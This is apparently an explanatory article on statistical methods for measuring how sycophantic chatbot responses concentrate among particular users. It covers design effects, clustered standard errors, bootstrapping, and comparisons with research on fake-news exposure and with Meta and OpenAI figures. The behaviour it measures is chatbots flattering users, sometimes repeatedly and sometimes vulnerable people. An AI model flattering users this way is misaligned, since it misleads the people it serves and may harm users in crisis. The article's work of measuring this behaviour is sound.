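In the concentrated case ρ is 0.64, and with 20 responses per user the variance is 13 times what chance would produce. Under the model, if one response to a user is sycophantic, the probability that another response to that user is also sycophantic is μ + ρ(1 − μ). This is 64% in the concentrated case and 1% in the uniform case. In the heavy-use population ρ is 0, because the formula already accounts for each user's n.

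But a single ρ cannot describe every kind of inequality. Under a beta distribution with the same mean and ρ as the concentrated case, about 2,600 users would get at least one sycophantic response and 1,400 would get at least five. The actual figures in the concentrated case are 4,900 and 1,000. They differ because the concentrated case has two separate groups of users, while the beta distribution treats users' rates as a continuum. An analyst should therefore compare the fitted model's counts with the observed ones, and switch to a model with two or more distinct groups if they disagree this much.

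The basic model also assumes that a user's rate is unrelated to how much they use the chatbot, which may well be false. It assumes too that a user's responses are independent once pᵢ is fixed. Carryover within a session violates this assumption and also raises ρ.

### Why counts and proportions belong together

A user can have a high count of sycophantic responses because of heavy use or a high rate, and the count alone doesn't show which. The proportion alone hides differences in total exposure, because a user with 2 sycophantic responses out of 10 and a user with 40 out of 200 both have a rate of 20%.

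In the heavy-use population, about 405 users reach a proportion of 20% by chance, nearly all of them with 2 out of 10. Almost none of them are among the 306 users who reach a count of five. In the concentrated case, almost all of the 1,000 badly affected users reach both thresholds. A table that groups users by both count and proportion would show this difference.

Even such a table does not show who the badly affected users are, meaning the 1,000 with p = 80%. Every measure above would stay the same if a different 1,000 users had that rate. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 users show signs of a mental health crisis, and that 500 of those 2,000 are badly affected. Then 25% of the users in crisis are badly affected, compared with about 0.5% of everyone else. A company would have to compute the measures separately for each group to see this difference.

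Age may be available from the account, but signs of a crisis would have to come from the chats or a survey. Inferring someone's health from their messages is intrusive, and EU law gives health data special protection. If a company has no legal basis for such inferences, it could survey volunteers and, with their consent, link their answers to their chats. Volunteers may differ from other users, and the company would have to withhold some results for very small groups because they could identify people.

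### What research on fake news found

Social media researchers faced the same problem earlier. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) linked 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records and estimated what each person could have seen between August and early December 2016. They counted a political tweet with a link to an outside website as an exposure if it came from an account the person followed. Fake news sources made up 5.0% of these exposures, and 1% of the people studied accounted for 80.0% of the exposures to fake news sources.

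Heavy use alone does not explain why exposure to fake news was so concentrated. The 1% of people with the most political exposures of any kind had 12% of all political exposures but 74% of those to fake news sources. If fake news had made up the same share of everyone's exposures, this group would have had only about 12% of the fake news exposures. The actual figures imply that fake news sources made up roughly 31% of this group's political exposures, against about 1.5% of everyone else's.

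After setting aside the outlier accounts, Grinberg and colleagues still found that people with ten times as many political exposures had double the proportion from fake news sources, and so twenty times as many fake news exposures. The average person's proportion was only 1.18%, far below the pooled 5.0%. The same gap between a user-averaged and a pooled rate arises whenever heavy users have higher rates.

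Grinberg and colleagues also used a baseline to interpret a high Gini coefficient, which was 0.96 for exposure to the 292 fake news sites. They drew 10,000 random sets of 292 other websites and computed the coefficient for each, which was typically around 0.73. In further comparisons, they matched the sites by volume or by audience size. Fake news exposure was more concentrated than exposure to 99.97% of all the sampled sets. This test differs somewhat from shuffling because it compares fake news with other content that people also choose unevenly.

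The 80.0% figure is an estimate of potential exposures, scaled up from a 10% sample of tweets, and a person may have read only a small part of them. The median account among the heaviest consumers of fake news had almost 4,700 political links a day in its feed, more than anyone would read. Grinberg and colleagues also thought it likely that many of the accounts most active with fake news were partly automated. The concentration in what people actually read could therefore have been lower or higher.

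The review *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that averages make the typical user's exposure look higher than it is and hide the small groups who are exposed often. It cites a study in which 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels. It recommends that platforms and researchers develop measures for the most exposed users, those in the tail of the distribution, and that platforms be held accountable on those measures.

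Shares and exposures are easy to confuse. In their review, Budak and colleagues write that untrustworthy sources made up 6.7% of the political links people saw on Twitter in 2016. In the original paper, 6.7% is the proportion among links people shared, and the proportion among exposures is 5.0%. Scientific American has reported that researchers also disagree about how much misinformation matters overall, but they dispute its effects and extent more than the finding that a few people see most of it.

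### Meta's count of views and its survey of users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a measure called prevalence. It is the estimated number of views of content that violates Meta's rules, divided by the estimated number of all views. Reviewers label a sample of views to estimate it, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one view (Facebook, 2019).

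Prevalence is better than a count of posts because a post that nobody saw does no harm. But prevalence is close to a per-response rate and has the same limitations. Meta says it assumes that impact is proportional to the number of views. Under that assumption, a thousand views by one person matter as much as one view by each of a thousand people.

The latest figures also show that labelling can affect measured prevalence. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. The company attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflow changes.

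Meta's internal surveys instead measured what its researchers called reach, the share of people who had seen or experienced a problem. In a survey from the summer of 2021, whose slides later became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) asked each respondent about five issues drawn at random from a list of 22, such as bullying, unwanted sexual advances or too many adverts. Respondents could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no". The middle answer was included because people would otherwise report older experiences as if they had happened that week, according to documents that Bejar (2023) published in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*.

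In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. The figure would have been higher if everyone had been asked about all 22. Some of the issues were minor, so the figure doesn't measure the share of users who suffered serious harm.

Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Facebook who worked on the surveys as a consultant, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's prevalence figures understate users' distressing experiences because they rely on a narrow definition (Bejar, 2023, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*). Well over 90% of the issues that people reported during his earlier time at Facebook did not technically break its rules. Prevalence also excludes private messages, where 68.6% of respondents who had recently received unwanted sexual advances said these had occurred.

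But the difference in units alone can create a large gap. UNN's *Whistleblower claimed that teenagers encountered harmful content hundreds of times more often than Meta reported* says Bejar testified at a trial in August 2026 that teenagers met graphic or violent content 100–400 times more often than Meta's reports indicated. Meta's figure of 0.01–0.02% appears to be a share of views, while the survey measured a share of people. If violating posts are spread evenly and everyone has 1,000 views a week, a prevalence of 0.01% of views would mean that about 10% of people see such a post each week, a percentage 1,000 times as high. So a ratio of several hundred does not by itself prove either measure wrong. Meta denied the states' allegations, and the California Attorney General later announced a proposed settlement.

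Instagram also asked people how often they had experienced an issue that week. It converted the answers into numbers, counting "2–3 times" as 2.5 and "10 or more" as 10, and multiplied the average by the share of people affected. Complaints about too many political posts ranked 12th by the share of people affected but 7th on this combined score.

The combined score would not reveal a small group with very high exposure, because multiplying the share of people affected by their average number of experiences gives the average for all users. Apart from rounding, the score would be 0.2 in both the uniform and the concentrated case. With Instagram's conversion, the concentrated case would look better than the uniform one, at 0.14 against 0.21, because someone with 16 sycophantic responses would count as having 10. The slides also gave the percentage of people in each frequency band, which is far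 more useful.

Splitting the survey results by age and gender shows differences that an overall average would hide. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, compared with 14.6% of boys. Boys of that age were more likely to have been bullied (14.4%, compared with 8.6% of girls).

Splitting results by group can also introduce errors. In October 2021 Bejar wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. The researchers later revised this to 13% because, as Bejar explains, the first figure was a percentage of only those teenagers who had reported some bad experience.

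Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic", as The Straits Times reported in *Nearly 1 in 5 young teens on Instagram report seeing unwanted nude images* (2026). People forget, misdate events and differ in what they find harmful. These flaws are a reason to publish survey results alongside log-based measures, because a count of views from logs also can't show what share of people were affected.

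### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A survey like Instagram's would probably work badly for sycophancy because users may not notice that a chatbot has flattered them, whereas people know when they have received an unwanted sexual advance. Users who do notice may be pleased, given that participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies more highly. A survey could ask how often the chatbot disagreed with the user or criticised their work, but researchers would still need to check the answers against the chats.

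Sycophancy is also harder to label. Grinberg and colleagues classified websites and could then apply each site's label to every tweet that linked to it. A chatbot writes a new response each time, and the same sentence can be fair praise in one session and sycophancy in another, so a classifier has to judge every response in context. Its errors may be more common for some users than for others. For instance, if it tends to misread emotional conversations as sycophantic, people who have many of them will appear to be a highly exposed group.

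Chat logs record exposure better than Twitter data did. Most tweets in a feed go unread, but users ask for a chatbot's responses and probably at least skim them. The company running the chatbot also has the complete record, so it doesn't need to reconstruct exposure from a sample of other people's posts.

The causes of exposure also differ. Twitter users filled their feeds by choosing whom to follow, and Budak and colleagues conclude that user demand drives most exposure to false and extreme content. Users' habits affect sycophancy too, but a user can receive a sycophantic answer to an ordinary question without seeking one out. The company's own model also writes every sycophantic response, and the company can retrain it. The high concentration of fake news exposure is therefore a reason to measure sycophancy in the same way, but it does not show that sycophancy is equally concentrated.

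## How much wider is the confidence interval when responses come from the same users?

A company that labels only a sample of its chats estimates the sycophancy rate, usually with a range called a 95% confidence interval. If the company drew many samples and calculated a range from each, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true rate.

Suppose a company picks 2,500 users at random, labels all 20 responses that each of them received in a week, and finds that 1% of the 50,000 responses are sycophantic. The textbook standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

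√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.01 × 0.99 / 50,000) ≈ 0.044 percentage points

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.91% to 1.09%. This formula treats the 50,000 responses as independent draws, which is correct in the uniform case, where every user has the same rate. In the concentrated case, where 1% of users have a rate of 80%, the interval should run from about 0.68% to 1.32%.

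### What a user's later responses add

If the first three responses to one user in the concentrated case are all sycophantic, that user almost certainly belongs to the group with p = 80%. The user's other 17 responses then add very little about how common such users are. One response from each of 17 other people would have given 17 more chances to find such a user.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between users:

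ρ = variance between users / (variance between users + variance within users)

For yes-or-no labels with an overall rate μ, the total variance is μ(1 − μ), and the between-user variance is the variance of the users' rates pᵢ. In the concentrated case these are about 0.0099 and 0.0063, so ρ, the between-user share of the total variance, is about 0.64. ρ is also the correlation between two responses picked at random from the same user.

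The effect on the standard error follows from adding up variances. If one label has variance σ², the sum of m independent labels has variance mσ². When all m labels come from one user, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ², and the total becomes

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets, which also appeared in the beta-binomial variance, is the design effect. As Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, it comes from survey research, where interviewers often question several people in the same neighbourhood. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would provide the same precision.

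In the concentrated case, the design effect of about 13 makes the interval 3.6 times as wide. The next table compares four samples of 50,000 responses, each with a rate of about 1%.

| Sample | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform case, 2,500 users with 20 responses each | 0 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.91% to 1.09% |
| Concentrated case, 2,500 users with 20 each | 0.64 | 13.1 | 3,800 | 0.68% to 1.32% |
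| Concentrated case, 25,000 users with 2 each | 0.64 | 1.6 | 30,500 | 0.89% to 1.11% |
| Concentrated case, 50,000 users with 1 each | 0.64 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.91% to 1.09% |

We can check the wide interval with a rough count. A sample of 2,500 users should contain about 25 badly affected users (p = 80%), but the number could easily be 10 higher or lower by chance. Each of them contributes about 16 sycophantic responses, and the ordinary users contribute about 99 in total. The sample therefore has 339 sycophantic responses (a rate of 0.68%) if it includes 15 badly affected users, and 659 (1.32%) if it includes 35.

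Labelling more responses from the same people would hardly narrow the interval. As the number of responses per user, m, grows, the effective number per user approaches 1/ρ, which is about 1.6 here. With 1,000 responses from each of the 2,500 users, the effective sample size would rise only from about 3,800 to 3,900. The same is true to a lesser degree at lower correlations. In Anglin's example of 400 texts, with a rate of 90% and ρ = 0.1, the interval is ±4.3 percentage points with 10 texts per person and ±9.3 points with 50.

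The design effect is small when each user appears only once or twice in the sample, even if ρ is high. The same formula applies to sessions. If 95% of the sampled users contribute one session and 5% contribute two, the design effect is only about 1.06 at ρ = 0.64. For each user, the relevant count is the number of sessions in the sample, and a user who had 50 sessions that week may have only one in it. This is relevant to the confidence intervals that Anthropic publishes.

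### Users with different numbers of responses

Real users differ greatly in how much they use a chatbot. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, warn that putting the average cluster size into the simple formula then understates the design effect. They give a version for clusters of different sizes, which simplifies to

1 + (Σnᵢ² / Σnᵢ − 1)ρ

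where nᵢ is the number of responses from user i. The fraction Σnᵢ² / Σnᵢ replaces m. It is the average cluster size as seen from the responses: pick a response at random, count how many responses its user has in the sample, and average over all responses. Heavy users have more responses to pick from, so this number exceeds the ordinary average.

In the earlier heavy-use population, 5% of users received 210 responses each and the rest received 10. The average user received 20 responses, but the average response went to a user who received 115. If ρ were 0.1, the simple formula, which uses 20, would give a design effect of 2.9, while the correct one, which uses 115, would give 12.4. Everyone in that population actually had the same rate, so ρ was 0 and the design effect was 1, because unequal use widens the interval only if users' rates also differ.

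A few users who send many prompts can widen the confidence interval a lot. In *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025), a field experiment, 282 people used a travel-planning chatbot. The median number of prompts was 2, but some outliers sent up to 136. Suppose 281 people had sent 2 prompts each and one had sent 136. The average number of prompts per user, weighted by how many prompts each user sent, would be 28. At ρ = 0.2, this gives a design effect of 6.4, while the unweighted average gives 1.3.

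### The clustered standard error

The design-effect formula needs an estimate of ρ and assumes that it applies equally to all users. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that can be calculated directly from the labels. Miller wrote it for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. With users in place of passages, it is

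√[SE² + (1/n²) Σᵤ Σᵢ Σⱼ (sᵤᵢ − s̄)(sᵤⱼ − s̄)], with j ≠ i

The first term, SE², is the square of the ordinary standard error. In the second term, sᵤᵢ is 1 if response i of user u is sycophantic and 0 otherwise, s̄ is the overall rate, and n is the total number of responses. The three sums together cover every ordered pair of different responses from the same user. They leave out pairs from different users because the method assumes that users are independent.

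Each pair of responses contributes the product of their deviations from the overall rate. With s̄ = 0.01, a pair of sycophantic responses adds 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. A mixed pair subtracts about 0.01, and a pair of non-sycophantic responses adds 0.0001. If sycophantic responses are spread randomly across users, these contributions roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the same users receive them repeatedly, the sum becomes large.

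A user with 16 sycophantic responses out of 20 has 240 ordered pairs of sycophantic responses and adds about 234 to the sum. Twenty-five such users add about 5,850, while the other 2,475 users together add about 60. After division by 50,000², the second term is about 12 times as large as the first. The standard error is 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.044, which again gives an interval of about 0.68% to 1.32%.

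There is a shorter way to calculate the same number. If user u has nᵤ responses, of which yᵤ are sycophantic, the clustered standard error is

√[Σᵤ (yᵤ − nᵤs̄)²] / n

apart from a negligible correction. Each user contributes the squared gap between their actual count and the count they would have at the overall rate. This version needs only two numbers per user, and it automatically allows for different amounts of use.

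Miller also compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real test results from Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in 10 languages, the ratio was 1.88. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

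### Correlations measured in 2026

Several 2026 papers report ρ or the design effect for language models, but they group responses or questions by something other than the user. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether models recommend the right maintenance action for industrial equipment, and derives many questions from each maintenance rule. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search to name professionals, such as the best estate agent in a city, and repeated each of 120 prompts five times per model. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects.

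| Source | Grouped by | ρ | Average group size | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Maintenance rule | 0.87–0.91 | About 45 questions | About 40 |
| Żatuchin | Prompt | 0.26 | 20 responses | 5.9 |
| *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* | Subject | Median 0.001 | About 859 questions | Median 1.88 |

For *DiagnosticIQ*, the correction reduces thousands of questions to an effective sample of about 130 and widens the confidence interval from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. Three leading models that scored within a point of one another are therefore statistically indistinguishable on the test. Żatuchin's 2,400 responses have an effective sample size of 407.

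A tiny ρ can still matter when groups are large. On MMLU-Pro, each subject has hundreds of questions, so the median ρ of 0.001 nearly doubles the variance. For one pair of models, ρ was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between those models came mainly from a few subjects. A low correlation within users can therefore matter to a company that has thousands of responses per user.

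*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audited 837 responses about cultural values and found that ρ was 0.27 when they were grouped by prompt and 0.19 when grouped by country. Its main results held after the correction. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that, outside AI, most values of ρ in studies that randomise whole groups lie between 0 and 0.20. The concentrated case's ρ of 0.64 is high compared with those values.

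None of these numbers can be used as the ρ of sycophancy between users. Repeated answers to one prompt are alike because the model gets the same text each time, whereas one user's messages vary. The experiments by Simhi and colleagues suggest that carryover within a session could add only a little. If each answer depends only on the one before, neighbouring answers in their data have a correlation of 0.14, which fades quickly for answers further apart, and the design effect for a long session is about 1.3. A design effect near 13 would require differences between users that last through the week.

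### Whether to group by session or by user

When a user has several sessions in the sample, the analyst should normally group by user. The clustered standard error then includes every pair of responses from that user, so it also captures carryover within sessions. Grouping by session leaves out pairs from different sessions. Suppose each user in the concentrated case has four sessions of five responses. Grouping by session gives a design effect of 3.6 and an interval of 0.84% to 1.16%, about half as wide as it should be.

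The right choice also depends on how the company collected the data. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues showing that a correlation within groups is not by itself a reason to adjust. The need to adjust depends on whether the researchers sampled whole groups or assigned whole groups to a treatment. For example, in a simulation by Anglin, ordinary intervals had about the right coverage at various values of ρ when the sample of 1,200 texts was drawn directly from the whole population of texts.

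A company that draws responses at random from all of a week's traffic can use the ordinary interval for that week's rate, whatever ρ is. It needs to group responses by user if it first samples users and then labels all their responses, or if it has the complete logs and wants to draw conclusions about users beyond those in them.

Public chat logs often lack a reliable user identifier. WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who shared their data in exchange for free access to GPT models, has only a scrambled version of each IP address and the user's country and state. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats each address as a user but interprets the results with caution. If one person appears under several addresses, the analysis treats their responses under different addresses as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. Merging several people under one address is less of a problem,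 because standard errors usually remain valid when the groups are too broad.

The numerator and denominator must also refer to the same unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a confidence interval for the share of prompts, 0.33% to 3.09%, but cannot calculate a rate per response.

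### Resampling whole users

The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula for the standard error. A program draws 2,500 users at random from the original 2,500, putting each one back after the draw so that some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps all the responses of every user it draws and calculates the rate. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

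The program must draw whole users, because drawing single responses would separate each user's responses and give the same narrow interval as the ordinary formula. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states the rule as resampling "the cluster and never the row". *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) applies it to 4,772 users, keeping each sampled user's full history and giving repeated copies of a user separate identifiers. Without them, a later count of sycophantic responses per user would merge the copies into one very heavily exposed person.

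The same resampling gives intervals for other measures, including the share of users with at least five sycophantic responses and the Gini coefficient. But it can only reuse users who are already in the sample, so if the most exposed users in the population are missing from the data, they will be missing from all 10,000 repetitions.

The hierarchical bootstrap resamples users, then resamples the responses within each user it draws. In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, Anglin found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time with the plain user bootstrap and 94.7% of the time with the hierarchical one. Both versions included a small adjustment for extreme proportions. With about three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary.

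### When a few users account for most of the sycophancy

Clustered intervals need many groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a standard minimum of about 50, and say that with 11–20 groups, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, has only 11 tasks, so it compares bootstrap intervals over tasks with intervals based on the t-distribution, which allows for small samples. The t-intervals were wider. For one comparison, only the bootstrap interval excluded zero, and the paper treats that result as unresolved.

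In the concentrated case, about 25 of the 2,500 users produce over 97% of the estimated variance. The calculation therefore depends mostly on a much smaller group than the full sample, even though 2,500 users seems safely above any such minimum. An analyst can check for this by listing the largest values of (yᵤ − nᵤs̄)² and calculating their share of the total.

With a smaller sample, even the clustered interval can be far from the true rate. In the concentrated case, a sample of 250 users would include 2.5 badly affected users on average, and about 8% of samples would include none. A sample with none would typically show a rate of about 0.2% and a clustered interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.3%, even though the true rate is 1%. Clustering can't correct this because it estimates the differences between users from those in the sample, who all have similar rates.

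Several methods adjust for small samples, but none is clearly suited to rare sycophancy. Anglin puts the effective sample size into intervals designed for extreme proportions, and reduces it further when there are few people. This worked well in simulations with a rate of 90% and ρ of about 0.1, but a rate of 1% with ρ = 0.64 is a much harder case. Kaur objects to putting an effective sample size into the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial model.

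Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested a Bayesian beta-binomial model on simulated groups of questions. Of the methods they compared, it was the only one whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should at all sample sizes. Intervals from clustered standard errors contained it too rarely in small samples. The model's prior, the assumption it makes before seeing the data, was that every average rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With few users and a behaviour as rare as 1%, that prior could pull the estimate upwards. The beta distribution also fits the concentrated case poorly, as the earlier comparison of user counts showed.

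### When no user reaches the threshold

Suppose none of the 2,500 sampled users had sustained exposure, that is, five or more sycophantic responses in the week. The ordinary formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying certainty that no users had sustained exposure. The rule of three instead gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n, where n is the number of randomly sampled users. If a share q of all users had sustained exposure, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n.

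For 2,500 users the limit is 0.12%. A chatbot with 100 million weekly users could still have up to 120,000 with sustained exposure. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the company would need a sample of 30,000 users with no cases. Kaur applies the same rule to safety tests, where the upper limit is 0.57% if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful outputs.

The n in the rule must count independent units. If none of the 50,000 responses were sycophantic, using n = 50,000 would give an upper limit of 3/50,000, or 0.006%, for the per-response rate, which could be far too low. Suppose 0.1% of users had p = 80% and everyone else had p = 0. The true rate would be 0.08%, 13 times that limit, yet about 8% of samples of 2,500 users would include no affected users. A design effect can't correct the limit here, because ρ can't be estimated when every label in the sample is the same.

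### Experiments that assign users but count responses

Companies often compare two versions of a model in an A/B test that randomises users. Treating responses as independent in that comparison again understates the standard error. Suppose each version has 2,500 users from the concentrated case and the versions don't really differ. The ordinary test would give a significant result about 59% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With the correct standard error, the two per-response rates would have to differ by about 0.45 percentage points to be significant, compared with 0.12 under the ordinary formula.

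Online advertising has the same problem. *Confidence intervals for AB-test* (2015) describes 500 simulated tests with no real difference between the versions. When the analysis treated each display of an advert as independent, differences appeared significant much too often. Treating each user as independent instead solved this.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, describe how Microsoft handled experiments that assigned treatments by user but measured results by page. They consider the simple design-effect formula of limited practical use because users differ in both their number of pages and their variability. The delta method instead calculates the variance of a ratio from two totals for each user, here the number of sycophantic responses and the number of all responses. For a large sample, it gives practically the same result as the clustered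 standard error. They also warn that a mixed-effects model, another common way to allow for clustering, weights all users equally. It would therefore estimate something closer to the user-averaged rate than to the per-response rate.

Another solution is to calculate one number per user before comparing the groups. Each user then counts as one observation, and ordinary methods apply. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) does this for nearly all the metrics in its experiments.

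Clustering can affect two measures of the same responses differently. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test of a customer-service assistant with 1,328 users in one group and 1,346 in the other. The share of responses that passed a user to a human at the user's request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share that only offered to do so fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The ordinary formula would give the first change a narrower interval, because its rates are closer to zero overall. But its published interval is wider, 3.2 percentage points against 2.3, which suggests that requests for a human clustered more strongly in particular users than offers did.

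Some experiments assign each new conversation, rather than each user, to a version of the system. The tests of software agents in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) did this, so the same person could use several versions. This balances users' habits across the versions, but it can't show how many people would have sustained exposure to sycophancy if they used only one. If the chatbot has a memory, one version's sycophancy could also affect later conversations with another.

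Even a correctly calculated interval may not answer a company's question, because users change what they ask in response to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. The better model succeeds as often as the weaker one on routine requests and more often on difficult ones. Its excellent first drafts encourage users to bring harder tasks, so its success rate over two turns is 81.1%, compared with 86.7% for the weaker model. Similarly, a chatbot that criticises weak business plans might discourage people from sharing them. Its sycophancy rate could then fall in an A/B test partly because users' messages had changed.

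This feedback also makes a user's turns depend on one another. In a simplified mathematical model, Li multiplies how sensitive the user's next prompt is to the last response by how sensitive the response is to the prompt. If the product is below 1, longer conversations still make the estimate more precise, but less so as the product approaches 1. If it is above 1, small early differences grow and the variance increases exponentially with the number of turns. The variance of a yes-or-no label can't exceed 0.25, so it couldn't keep growing this way, but the result is another reason to recruit more users instead of collecting longer conversations from the same ones.

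### The same interval for different groups of users

These corrections all make the interval more accurate, but it still describes only the average. About 1,000 users per 100,000 have sustained exposure in the concentrated case, compared with about 1,400 under the earlier beta distribution with the same mean and ρ. Both have a design effect of 13, so a sample of 2,500 users would have the same expected interval in either case.

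By counting users directly, the company can use the sample to estimate how many people are affected. If 25 of the 2,500 sampled users have sustained exposure, the per-user rate is 1%. The Wilson interval, which suits small proportions, runs from 0.68% to 1.47%, or about 680 to 1,470 people per 100,000. This calculation needs no design effect because each user counts only once. However, 25 affected users are too few for many of the group comparisons needed to learn who is affected. For example, if five of them were teenagers, the interval for teenagers' share of the affected group would run from about 9% to 39%.

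## What do the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic say about repeated exposure?

As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the share of its users who repeatedly receive sycophantic responses. Three publications come closest. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both a share of users and a share of messages for several signs of distress. Anthropic's study of personal guidance gives a sycophancy rate by session. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

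| Publication | Unit | Period | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users and messages | One week in 2025 | Real traffic, size not given | Signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages |
| Anthropic, personal guidance | Sessions, one per user | March and April 2026 | 37,657 sessions that sought guidance | Sycophancy in 9% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Sessions | 12–19 December 2025 | 1,499,397 sessions | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% |

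### OpenAI's shares of users and messages

OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the shares were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Since each pair describes the same signs in two units, it allows a rough estimate of how often the flagged users were flagged:

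flagged messages per flagged user = m × (share of messages flagged) / (share of users flagged)

where m is the average number of messages per user in a week. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, put ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 at 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 26 each. Their count for consumer plans in late June, 2.627 billion a day, gives nearly the same weekly total.

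Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* instead combined the 18 billion messages with about 800 million users, which gives 22 or 23 messages per user. The July figures match better because both come from the same month, but the average may have changed by the week that OpenAI measured. Chatterji and colleagues found that use per person had grown among both early and late adopters, but that late adopters wrote less.

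The table uses both averages.

| | Emotional attachment | Psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages flagged | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Share of users flagged | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Share of users expected if flags fell on messages at random | 0.67–0.77% | 0.22–0.26% |
| Flagged messages per flagged user | 4.5–5.1 | 3.2–3.7 |
| The same, allowing for rounding in the published shares | 3.6–6.2 | 1.5–5.9 |

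If flags fell on messages at random, a user with 26 messages would have just under a 0.8% chance of at least one attachment flag (1 − 0.9997²⁶), and nearly all affected users would have exactly one. OpenAI found only about a fifth as many affected users, with four or five flagged messages each. The estimate for psychosis or mania is much less certain, because the published 0.01% is rounded and could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. But even at 0.005%, random flags would have reached more users than OpenAI found.

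The calculation assumes that one flagged message was enough to flag a user, which OpenAI did not state. If several were needed, some flagged messages would belong to users outside the 0.15%, and the average for users within it would be lower. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI counted only the messages that users wrote, as Chatterji and colleagues did. If it counted ChatGPT's replies too, the flagged users would average about 10 flagged messages instead of five.

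OpenAI warns that it had to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Random errors would mostly affect different people once each. At 26 messages per user, there are about five attachment flags for every flagged user, so random errors can make up at most about a fifth of the flags. But the classifier can also make repeated errors on the same user's messages, for example if someone is writing a romance novel with ChatGPT.

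If everyone's messages are equally likely to be flagged, unequal use explains only a small part of the concentration. At such a low rate, a person's chance of a flag is almost proportional to how many messages they send, so the share of users who get a flag hardly depends on how the messages are divided among them. If 1% of users sent 500 messages a week and the rest sent about 21, random flags would reach 0.76% of users, compared with 0.77% with equal use.

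Unequal use matters more if the people who show signs of attachment also write the most. Five flagged messages are about 19% of the messages from someone who sends 26 a week, but about 2% for someone who sends 260. OpenAI's figures are consistent with either case.

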